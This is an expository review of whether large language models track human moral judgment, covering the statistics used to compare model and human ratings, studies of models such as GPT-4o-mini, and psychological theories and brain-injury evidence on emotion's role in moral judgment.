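# Can large language models track human moral judgment? Text-based prediction, emotion, and the limits of agreement

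## What it would mean for a language model to track moral judgment

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to rate the act of closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor can get in. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), the average rating was −2.36. They gave the same scenario ten times to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and its average rating was −3.47. Both averages put the act on the unethical side of the scale, but the model's was more than a point lower. The model's ratings also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 1.78 for the human ratings.

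A moral judgment is an evaluation of an act or a person as right, wrong, good or bad, given as a verdict or a rating. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily produce such judgments, and a research field now compares them with people's. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that test the moral competence of LLMs, with the yearly output doubling about every 14 months. Most of the tests use scenarios, which are short written descriptions of an act. On scenarios like the elevator one, model and human averages often correlate strongly. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 for GPT-3.5. Whether such a correlation shows that a model tracks human moral judgment depends on what "tracking" means.

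### How a model learns, and how researchers get a rating from it

An LLM starts as a text predictor. During training it receives enormous amounts of writing and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Schröder and colleagues compare this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which likelier words occupy more sides. The procedure contains no explicit rules about right and wrong, but if writers who describe a door closed on an old neighbor mostly call it "rude" and seldom "kind", the model will tend to give "rude" a higher probability after a similar description.

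Developers then train the text predictor further, first on examples of instructions with good answers and usually also on human raters' preferences between answers. This post-training turns the predictor into an assistant and can change the opinions it expresses. Dillion and colleagues, drawing on earlier survey research, note that GPT models over-represent the views of liberal, richer and highly educated people, while some models not trained on human feedback are closer to the views of moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic respondents. A finished assistant's moral ratings therefore reflect both what people have written and what raters preferred, and testing only that assistant can't separate the two.

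Schröder and colleagues got the elevator rating with a three-part prompt. It gave the instruction that the human participants had read, including the scale and a warning that some of the behaviors might seem bizarre but were not errors, then sample scenarios with ratings, and then the new scenarios. They sent each query ten times and took the mean, because the model's answer can vary. The sample ratings show the model how people use the scale, so they may account for some of any later match in level between its ratings and people's. Dillion and colleagues supplied 16 sample ratings.

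Wording and layout can also affect a model's answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore asked about each scenario in three question forms, with the two possible actions in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60 answers per scenario.

Researchers can also read a model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling its answer many times. In the standard version, described in the 2023 paper *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they give the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability of each answer option as the next token. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. It ran GPT-5.2 and four other models with their reasoning modes off, because the probabilities are not available after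 a model reasons. Its results therefore describe models that answer without first reasoning through the case.

A researcher can also ask the model to estimate how a population would divide over the options. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) rightly treats this as a separate task from answering, since a model may describe a split in opinion that never appears in its own repeated answers.

### Five meanings of tracking

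With ratings from people and from a model in hand, one could say that the model tracks human moral judgment if

- it ranks acts as people do, from worst to best;
- it gives each act the same rating that people give on average;
- it reproduces how people disagree, with the right share of answers at each point of the scale;
- it changes its rating when the case changes in a way that matters, about as much as people change theirs;
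- it relies on the same reasons.

A model that matched every average rating would also match the ranking. Otherwise, success on one of these criteria guarantees very little about the others, and each of the usual statistics measures only one or two of them.

### Ranking acts and matching their ratings

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how well two sets of ratings rise and fall together. For each scenario i, let aᵢ be the human mean for that scenario minus the average of the human means over all scenarios, and let bᵢ be the same thing for the model. Then

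r = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

The result runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting the averages removes any constant gap, so a model that rated every act two points too kindly would lose nothing. Dividing by the square root removes the scale. Suppose people's means for five acts are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and a model gives 1.3 times each: −3.9, −1.3, 0, 1.3 and 3.9. The top of the fraction is 1.3 × 20 = 26. The bottom is √(20 × 33.8), which is also 26, so r is exactly 1. Yet the model is wrong about four of the five acts. Its absolute errors, the distances between its ratings and the human means, are 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and their mean is 0.48 points. (Strictly, r measures closeness to a straight line. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks and so tests the ordering alone.)

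The elevator study shows the same thing in real data. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 original scenarios correlated with people's at 0.99, but they differed from people's by about 0.9 points on average, based on the means that Schröder and colleagues published. The model's rating was more extreme in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

The 0.99 correlation is also easier to reach than it looks. People rated 16 of those acts clearly good and 14 clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and +2.4. A program that gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1, without rating any wrong as worse than another, would also correlate with the same human means at 0.99. A high r over a mix of good and bad acts can come almost entirely from telling the two apart.

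Absolute error has the opposite weakness. Suppose people's mean ratings of four acts are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and a model answers 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The mean absolute error is only 0.2 points, but r is 0, because the model's answers are all close to neutral but don't track which acts people rate higher. This is why careful studies report both measures. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), which compared models with international surveys, used correlation to measure overall fit and absolute error to find the topics with the largest misses, the worst of which was political violence.

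### Matching the average and matching the people

Both statistics use averages, and an average may not match any individual's judgment. If half of the people asked rate an act −3 and the other half rate it +3, their mean is 0. A model that always rates the act 0 has no error by the measures above, even though nobody gave that rating.

To catch this, researchers compare response distributions, the share of answers at each point of the scale. One common measure is total variation distance. If P(k) is the share of people who choose answer k and Q(k) the model's share, then

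TV = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, describe total variation distance (TV) as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions equal. In the split case, TV is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1, its maximum, because everyone would have to change. When there are only two possible verdicts, TV is the difference between the percentage of humans and the percentage of model responses choosing one of them. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used this difference for dilemmas from an advice forum, and queried the model once per human judgment so that there were as many model verdicts as human ones.

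Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. A model that answered −2 half of the time and +2 the other half would also score 1 on the split case, because none of its answers matches a human one exactly, even though it captures the disagreement. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, takes the gap between answers into account. It treats each distribution as piles of earth along the scale and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the number of points it travels. For the model that always answers 0, half of the earth moves three points down and half moves three points up, so the distance is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 points. For the model that answers −2 and +2, the distance is 1 point.

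Querying one model ten times is not equivalent to asking ten people, and Dillion and colleagues go so far as to say that any given LLM can stand in for only a single participant. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition that is not confined to morality, found that repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability among people, those from Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and those from Claude Opus 10%. Even models that followed the human mean reasonably well varied less than people did. A model's answers could also have the same standard deviation as people's but be distributed differently, so matching the standard deviation would not show that a model reproduces the human distribution.

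### The error a perfect predictor would still make

None of these distances is likely to reach zero, because the human data come from a sample. A second group of people from the same population would give a slightly different average and spread of answers to the same question.

The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, gives the size of this effect for an average. Schröder and colleagues randomly assigned their 374 usable participants to one of two versions of the scenarios, so about 187 people rated the original elevator sentence. With a standard deviation of 1.78, the standard error is roughly 0.13 points. A predictor that knew the population's true average would typically miss the sample's average by about 0.1 points, or by about 0.3 if there were only 20 raters. GPT-4o-mini missed by 1.11, which chance in the choice of raters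 cannot explain. This noise also lowers r, so even a predictor that knew every population average would score below 1.

For distributions, researchers can measure the limit directly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos split groups of real respondents to US opinion surveys into random halves and computed the total variation distance between the halves. The surveys covered topics such as politics, science and religion, not moral scenarios. The distance averaged 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, such as age or religion, and 0.147 for the smaller groups defined by three. A model's score of 0.15 may therefore be as good as possible for a small group but would be a real failure for a large one.

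Comparisons with human agreement need the same care. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 moral questions. The models matched the majority of three human annotators on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. These similar figures don't show that the models did as well as a person, because a majority is a steadier target than a single annotator. If each item had three two-way votes, 88.1% agreement between annotators means that each sided with the majority about 94% of the time on average, though this figure is inflated because an annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

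### Following changes in the case, and for the right reasons

All of this concerns fixed scenarios. A person who understands why it is unkind to shut out a neighbor will also see when shutting someone out is no longer unkind. Schröder and colleagues changed one word so that the elevator door closed on "an elderly mosquito". People's average rating rose from −2.36 to +1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's moved from −3.47 to −3.28. One item proves little about models in general, but it shows that matching people's ratings of the original sentence doesn't test whether a model will respond as people do when the scenario changes.

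A model that tracks moral judgment should change its ratings when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when only the layout of the question does. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of a law-abiding person who might refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger yet do it for their own child. They compared 22 models with people on original and altered dilemmas, and found that a model's agreement with people on the originals was a poor guide to whether its shifts resembled theirs. The comparison with people covered only 20 scenarios, so the figures for individual models are rough.

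The most demanding sense of tracking moral judgment requires a model to match people's reasons. Two judges who condemn the same act, one because it broke a promise and the other because it was disrespectful, will disagree about a case in which someone keeps a promise rudely. Machidon and colleagues found this kind of divergence despite high agreement on verdicts, and *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a related divergence in its title. The reason a model gives also may not be what produced its verdict. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one tested verdicts, 48% asked for justifications, and none checked whether the justifications grounded the verdicts.

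Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating a crowd's average as the correct answer, since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. The objection is sound, but it concerns whether a model judges well rather than whether it tracks human judgment, because a model could track human judgment faithfully, prejudices included, and still judge badly.

### Why text might carry moral information

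Much of what people write is moral. They praise and blame, complain about neighbors, defend themselves, and argue over who was in the wrong. This makes it less surprising that a text predictor can get anywhere near human ratings. Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from a section of Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Between July and December 2024 they collected 22,451 posts with 684,360 direct replies, the great majority of which gave a verdict and a reason. LLMs train heavily on Reddit. The researchers had the posts rewritten to remove the forum's style, then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each one came from there. Only 7.2% of the posts were never identified in three attempts. The model had clearly seen stories of this kind before, though it may have recognized the genre more than the particular post.

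Scenarios also tend to put the morally important facts into words. Dillion and colleagues suggest that judgments depend heavily on whether someone acted on purpose, whether damage followed and whether the victim was vulnerable. A sentence usually states or strongly implies all three. In the elevator sentence, the words "elderly" and "before" convey much of this information.

However, the written record covers some groups far better than others. The same researchers expect models to do best on English speakers in Western countries, who wrote most of the training text, and to fail for peoples such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose cultures hardly appear in it. The record also contains only what people chose to put into words. A forum comment records the writer's verdict and the argument for it, but only sometimes the anger or disgust that may have come first.

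## How emotion and intuition are thought to shape human moral judgment

Psychologists disagree about whether the anger or disgust comes first. Much of their debate has focused on two imaginary emergencies. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can save them by turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley and kills him. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone may harm one person to save several, and the numbers are the same in each. Yet the review *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) reports that a great majority of people favor the sacrifice in the switch case and only a small minority do in the footbridge case. Any theory of moral judgment has to explain this gap, and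 the main theories differ over where feeling enters the explanation.

### Three claims about emotion

Suppose someone reads the footbridge dilemma, feels a jolt of horror and answers that pushing the man is wrong. At least three accounts fit what happened:

- Emotion caused the judgment. Without the horror, the reader would not have called the push wrong.
- Emotion made an existing judgment harsher. The reader would have called the push wrong anyway, and the horror turned "wrong" into "very wrong".
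- Emotion followed the judgment. The reader recognized the push as a wrongful killing and was horrified by that.

Horror at the push could cause a reader to judge it wrong, amplify that judgment, or follow from it. A drug that removed only the horror would separate these accounts. If the horror caused the judgment, the reader would no longer call the push wrong. If it only amplified the judgment, the reader would give a milder rating, and if it came afterwards, the reader's answer would not change. Without such a drug, the accounts are hard to tell apart. A correlation between how upset people feel and how harshly they judge is compatible with all three, and an experiment in which extra disgust produces harsher ratings of acts that people already disliked supports only amplification.

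"Emotion" is ambiguous too. Horror at the push is an integral emotion, because the act itself causes it, while irritation left over from a traffic jam is an incidental emotion, unrelated to the act. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack et al., 2022) also distinguishes bodily arousal (gut feelings) from appraisals of the act, such as a rating of how disgusting it is. Someone can sincerely rate the push as horrifying while their pulse stays level, so such a rating is weak evidence that a gut feeling influenced their judgment.

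### Intuition first, reasons later

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) makes the boldest case that feelings cause moral judgments. It opens with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with two forms of contraception, and are glad they did. Most people immediately call this wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, until they remember the contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, though the story rules that out. Many eventually admit that they can't explain their judgment but still hold it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

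Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in order to reach a moral judgment. A moral intuition, by contrast, is a moral judgment that appears in consciousness suddenly, with a sense of good or bad attached, and without awareness of any steps that led to it. His social intuitionist model connects the two through six links. Applied to the footbridge dilemma, they look like this:

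1. Reading about the push sets off a flash of disapproval, and the verdict "wrong" arrives with it (intuitive judgment).
2. Asked why, the reader searches for arguments that support the verdict, perhaps that the man's body might not stop a trolley (post hoc reasoning). Haidt treats attempts to change the facts of a story as a sign of this.
3. The reader puts the argument to a friend. It works if it triggers a new intuition in the friend, and its logic matters much less (reasoned persuasion).
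4. The friend also shifts a little just from hearing the reader's verdict, with no argument at all (social persuasion).
5. Occasionally the reader counts the lives and overrides the intuition by sheer logic (reasoned judgment). Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak.
6. The reader imagines being one of the five workers, and this sets off a competing intuition (private reflection).

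Reasoning has a larger role in Haidt's social intuitionist model than people often assume. Four of the model's six links involve reasoning, and Haidt holds that three of those can change a judgment. In his account, this mostly happens when people influence one another, while a person reasoning alone tends to look for arguments that support the judgment they have already made. Much of his evidence came from outside the study of morality, and he presented the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact.

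Haidt explicitly rejects the opposition between emotion and thought. In his account, intuition and reasoning are both forms of cognition, and the feeling in an intuition can be as slight as a sense of like or dislike. A quick "that's wrong" without a churning stomach would count as an intuition. His model doesn't explain why, in the trolley cases, pushing someone should trigger a stronger intuition than flipping a switch.

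### Two processes in competition

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues offered an answer in a series of papers that began in 2001. According to Cushman's summary of their dual-process theory, a controlled, cognitive process favors saving the larger number in both cases. An automatic, emotional process produces an aversion to doing harm in an up-close and personal way, and only the footbridge dilemma engages it. This explains why the verdicts differ and why the footbridge dilemma, where the two processes conflict, feels harder.

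Philosophers call the choice to push utilitarian, because it aims at the best total outcome, and the refusal deontological, because it treats some acts as wrong regardless of the outcome. Greene compares the moral brain to a camera, according to Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*. Emotional responses are like the preset modes, which are fast and efficient but inflexible, and reasoning is like the manual mode.

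The simple version of this theory, with emotion on one side and reason on the other, can't be right. Cushman points out that knowing five is more than one doesn't move anyone to act, so the process that favors pushing must also involve being motivated by caring that more people live. The process that opposes pushing must use a good deal of information, because it has to distinguish a push from a switch. Greene has conceded much of this. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) calls the distinction between affect and cognition "somewhat artificial, but undeniably useful". The encyclopedia article *Dual process theory (moral psychology)* describes another of Greene's replies, that the feelings behind deontological judgments resemble an alarm, while those behind utilitarian judgments resemble a currency, which people can weigh. The philosopher Selim Berker objects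 that this lacks empirical support.

Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, disputes a different part of the theory, the pairing of automatic processes with deontological verdicts and controlled processes with utilitarian ones. He argues that the supposed signs of utilitarian reasoning more likely reflect moral deliberation that is at odds with utilitarianism. For example, someone who thinks hard about the footbridge case might be weighing the man's rights against a duty to rescue, which is slow and effortful but doesn't involve adding up lives.

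### Aversion as a learned value

Cushman keeps the two processes but replaces the contrast between emotion and reason with one between assigning value to actions and assigning value to their expected outcomes. He takes this distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment.

The outcome-based process, which researchers call model-based, works from a mental map of what leads to what. It looks ahead along each branch and picks the action with the best result. For the trolley cases the map is tiny, with one death on one branch and five on the other. The action-based process, called model-free, has no map. It stores a single value for each action in a given situation and corrects it after each experience:

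new value = old value + α × (what happened − old value)

Here α is a fraction that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a toddler is at first indifferent to pushing other children, so pushing has a value of 0, and each push leads to tears and a scolding, with a combined value of −1. If α is 0.3, the value of pushing falls to −0.3 after one push, −0.51 after two and about −0.66 after three. The child learns to dislike pushing without having to remember what happened after any particular push.

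Values of this kind can persist after the reasons for them are gone. In a classic experiment, researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed them until they lost interest in eating. Under some conditions the rats went back to pressing. Cushman explains the footbridge dilemma in a similar way. Pushing a person, unlike flipping a switch, has nearly always ended badly, so the act carries a negative value that the prospect of saving five lives doesn't change.

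The account also covers a subtler difference between the two cases: the man's death on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting it. Cushman suggests that people learn to assign value to choosing particular goals, as well as to bodily movements. Planning to push the man requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has led to bad outcomes in the past, while throwing the switch requires only the subgoal "divert a train".

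In this account, feeling is the negative value itself, and since both processes assign values, both involve feeling. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, extend the idea to other people's acts, arguing that a person's aversion to doing something contributes to their condemning others who do it.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third, Pavlovian system. It responds to the prospect of something bad with a fixed reflex, which is to hold back. She compares the three systems to experts who vote. Their values for an action are summed, and a formula called softmax turns the total into a probability of choosing it. With two options, and V as the total advantage of acting over doing nothing, the simplest version is

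P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

In an example with invented numbers, the model-based system gives pushing the man +2 for the lives saved, the model-free system gives it −2 because of what pushing usually leads to, and the Pavlovian system gives it −1. V is then −1, and the chance of pushing is about 27%. In a second case, a switch opens a trapdoor under the man, so that he falls onto the tracks and stops the trolley. If the model-free value is now 0 and the other values are unchanged, V is +1 and the chance of using the switch is about 73%. Real judgments shift in the same direction, since people endorse the trapdoor much more readily than the push.

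People still judge the trapdoor to be worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track. Crockett proposes that this is because people tend to stop following a branch of the mental map once they meet something awful on it. If each life saved counts as +1 and the death as −1, acting is worth +4 in both cases. In the side-track case, saving the five lies on a separate branch from the death, so a person who stops at the death leaves out only the −1, and the value of acting rises to +5. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only through the man's death, so stopping there leaves out their rescue too, and the value falls to 0.

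These accounts are unusually precise about how an aversion could form, and Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues later tested the learning part in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020). The accounts are less convincing about what makes an aversion moral. People learn to avoid hot stoves without thinking it wrong to touch one, so something beyond learned value must distinguish judging an act wrong from being averse to doing it. Cushman acknowledges that learning does not explain every aversion, and cites evidence that disgust at sibling incest is partly innate.

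### A template of harm

Perceived harm may be the missing ingredient. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) define harm as involving two minds, an intentional agent who causes damage and a vulnerable victim who suffers it. Whether an act seems harmful depends on how people perceive both minds and the causal link between them, so people can honestly disagree about it. Schein and Gray hold that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how much negative feeling it produces, and how much harm they perceive in it.

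In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray argue that people judge an act by comparing it with a template of this agent-and-victim pair, and that closer matches produce firmer judgments. The push on the footbridge fits almost perfectly, because the agent intends the man to be hit and directly causes it, and the victim can't defend himself. The switch fits less well, because the agent directs the action at the trolley. The five workers are in danger from a machine, which has no mind and so can't be the agent. In this theory, feeling contributes to the verdict alongside the perception of harm.

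People also infer harm from immorality. When an act already seems immoral, they tend to see a victim in it, which Schein and Gray call dyadic completion. They therefore disagree with Haidt about the story of the brother and sister. When people bring up birth defects or family shame, Haidt thinks they are inventing reasons for a judgment they have already made. A dyadic theorist thinks they are describing harm they really do perceive, however little the story supports it. The dispute is partly about timing, since harm that people perceive at once is hard to dismiss as a later excuse. But if completion can always supply a victim, the theory risks fitting any moral judgment, and a critique on the SPSP site raises the question of whether the promise to reduce all of morality to harm is too good to be true.

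### Replies that give thinking more of the work

The legal scholar John Mikhail starts from the point that readers must understand that an act is a push before it can horrify them. His theory of universal moral grammar draws on linguistics. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and Mikhail proposes that they judge acts in a similar way. In his account, the mind turns a story into a tree of causes and intentions, then applies rules that the person may never have put into words. In the footbridge case, the man's death is on the path from the push to the rescue, while in the switch case the death is on a side branch. A rule that forbids killing as a means but sometimes permits it as a side effect gives the usual verdict in both cases. Reaching this verdict doesn't require emotion, and the horror can come afterwards.

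Cushman reports that that rule's distinction between means and side effect accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two cases. But pushing the man seems worse than dropping him through a trapdoor, even though he is a means in both cases, so the grammar needs a further rule about physical contact. Crockett accepts something like Mikhail's tree as the first stage of judgment but objects that Mikhail's theory lacks a biologically plausible account of how the mind assigns values to the outcomes and combines them.

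The philosopher Peter Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, rejects the view that moral intuitions are automatic, "button-pushing" reactions. He cites neuroscience research that describes the affective system as a flexible learner. If he is right, reluctance to push the man could draw on a lifetime's evidence about what happens when people use force on one another, and it might be a better guide than the person's stated reasons. Greene (2017) replies that intuitions that feel like moral duties may simply reflect the computational limits of affective learning. He and Railton agree that moral philosophy needs a better understanding of the mechanisms behind moral intuitions.

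In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that moral judgment is mostly a matter of inference, much of it fast and unconscious. Part of his dispute with Haidt is over how to define "reasoning". If someone unconsciously moves from "this uses the man as a tool" to "this is wrong", May counts that as reasoning, while Haidt, whose definition requires conscious steps, counts it as intuition. Their substantive disagreement is over how much feeling adds once the inference is made, and May thinks it adds little.

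### What each theory predicts for a learner that has only text

These theories are about people, so applying them to a language model takes some extrapolation. The dyadic theory gives the most hopeful forecast, because short scenarios usually state an agent, a harm and a victim. A learner that picks up this template from text should agree well with people when all three are explicit, and less well when people infer a victim who isn't mentioned. Moral grammar also favors learning from text, since sentences convey well who did what to whom and why, but it implies a stricter test. A learner with the right rules should change its verdict when the tree of causes and intentions changes, even if nearly all the words stay the same. May's view also favors learning from text, though writers may seldom spell out inferences that they make unconsciously.

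On the learned-value accounts, a learner could learn many moral aversions without any experience of its own. Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, but Cushman cites evidence that people can also come to attach a negative value to an act by watching others or being told about it. Text contains a vast amount of such instruction, but it doesn't cover events in proportion to how often they happen. People write about shootings much more than playground shoves, even though shoves are more common. A text-only learner might therefore match people on familiar kinds of harm but misjudge the strength of their aversion to other kinds. It would also lack the fixed Pavlovian reflex in Crockett's account, though it could still learn from the verdicts that the reflex helps to produce.

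Read simply, Greene's theory predicts that a learner with no emotional alarm would count lives and push the man in the footbridge dilemma. That dilemma is a poor test of the prediction, because people have written about it so much that a model could learn the usual answer without anything like an alarm. An unfamiliar case of close-up violence would be a better test.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the elevator study were almost always more extreme than people's. If emotion mainly makes judgments harsher, one might instead expect a learner without feelings to rank acts correctly but rate them too mildly. This result doesn't refute amplification in humans, since the model learned from text already influenced by human feelings, and its extreme ratings may have other causes.

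Haidt's model gives the most reason for pessimism about whether language models can track human moral judgment. He holds that reasoning can move to any machine that follows rules, but that intuition depends on the brain and body that house it. He also argues that children learn their culture largely without words, by watching, imitating and taking part, while researchers elicit that knowledge in words. His example is the Indian state of Orissa, where children grow up among rules about which spaces and parts of the body are pure. An American visitor can learn these rules as facts without sensing that a breach is wrong. Haidt cites a similar finding about Japanese children who spent a few years in California. Those who arrived after age 15 could state American norms of friendship, but the norms never came to feel self-evident.

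A model trained on text resembles the visitor. It should be good at stating norms and very good at producing the reasons people give after the fact, because writing is full of both. Under Haidt's theory, it could also get the verdicts right. When a feeling leads thousands of people to write "that's disgusting", a model can learn from what they wrote, whether or not it feels anything. Its failures should come on acts that repel people on sight but that few people describe or argue about.

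## What experiments and brain injuries show about emotion's part

No drug removes only the horror of the push, so researchers use other methods to study emotion's part in moral judgment. Some scan people's brains while they judge a case. Others question patients whose brain injuries have blunted their emotions, or give healthy volunteers a feeling unrelated to the case, such as disgust at a bitter drink. The experiments with unrelated disgust produced some of the best-known findings in moral psychology, but those findings have held up less well than those from the other two methods.

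### Brain scans and response times

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) scanned two groups of nine people while they judged whether a proposed action in each of 60 dilemmas was "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers called a moral dilemma personal if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group without merely redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the man off the footbridge is therefore personal, while diverting the trolley is impersonal.

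Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, people took longer to approve a personal harm than to reject one, but the other dilemmas showed no such difference. The researchers interpreted the delay as the time it takes to give an answer that conflicts with an emotional response.

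The scans alone can't show whether emotion caused the judgments or resulted from them, so the causal argument rested on the response times. But in 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the delay depended on a few personal dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly. Without those items, the difference was no longer reliable. A later study that used dilemmas from the same set included one of this kind, which asks whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Fast rejections of such proposals lower the average time for all rejections, regardless of how long people take to answer the footbridge case.

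Greene and his colleagues had called their personal-impersonal distinction a useful "first cut", and the reanalysis supports their caution. Their follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), gave a larger role to brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and control, but it also relied on brain scans.

### Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

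The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPC), in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps to generate emotions and the bodily responses that go with them. Adults who suffer damage there usually keep their intelligence and can still state moral rules, but they show much less compassion, shame and guilt. They are the closest real equivalent to people who have taken the imaginary drug.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six patients with prefrontal damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The patients with prefrontal damage answered like the others on the 18 non-moral scenarios and the 11 impersonal dilemmas, but they accepted more of the harms in the 21 personal ones. If emotion only follows judgment, they should have answered like the others on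 the personal dilemmas too.

That difference came from 13 scenarios that divided the comparison groups, such as smothering one's baby to save others. The patients were more willing than either group to accept the act in all 13. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other injured group. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if 40% of healthy people accepted an act, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 76% of the patients did.

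The patients also rejected all eight of the personal scenarios that the comparison groups rejected almost unanimously, though healthy raters found those acts about as emotional as the other 13. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on rules they could state, one against harming people and one in favor of the greatest total benefit. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks the first rule and isn't justified by the second, so a patient can condemn it without the usual feelings. Those feelings seem to matter when the two rules conflict, as when smothering a baby would save other people.

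Six patients is a very small sample, but later studies found similar results. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, VMPC patients choose the utilitarian option in personal dilemmas more often than controls, decide faster and show weaker skin conductance responses, a measure of bodily arousal. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites work by Moretto and colleagues showing that healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse of the VMPC pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved fewer sacrifices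 than controls and showed raised arousal.

The VMPC's role is less certain than these results might suggest. The same review describes patients who neglect intentions and judge attempted or accidental harm mainly by its outcome, which doesn't look like a simple loss of feeling. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) describes the region's precise function as still underspecified.

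In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. VMPC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which costs them money and looks like too much emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotional responsiveness can't easily explain both findings. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. This explanation is plausible, and family reports of the patients' behavior support it, but it is hard to refute because it allows one injury to produce both too little feeling and too much.

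The study has two further limits. The patients were adults when the damage occurred, so they had learned right from wrong with their emotions intact. They also answered a question about what they would choose ("Would you … in order to …?"), and a person can consistently say that they would smother the baby and that doing so would be wrong.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. If blunted feeling changes moral judgment, people with the disorder should answer like the VMPC patients. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 of the same dilemmas, in Dutch, to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. A separate stress test raised the hormone cortisol in both comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopathic group.

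All three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and the groups did not differ reliably (F(2, 69) = 0.21, p = 0.81). Cima and colleagues conclude that emotion is not necessary for judging moral dilemmas, and that people with psychopathy have normal moral knowledge but don't care about it.

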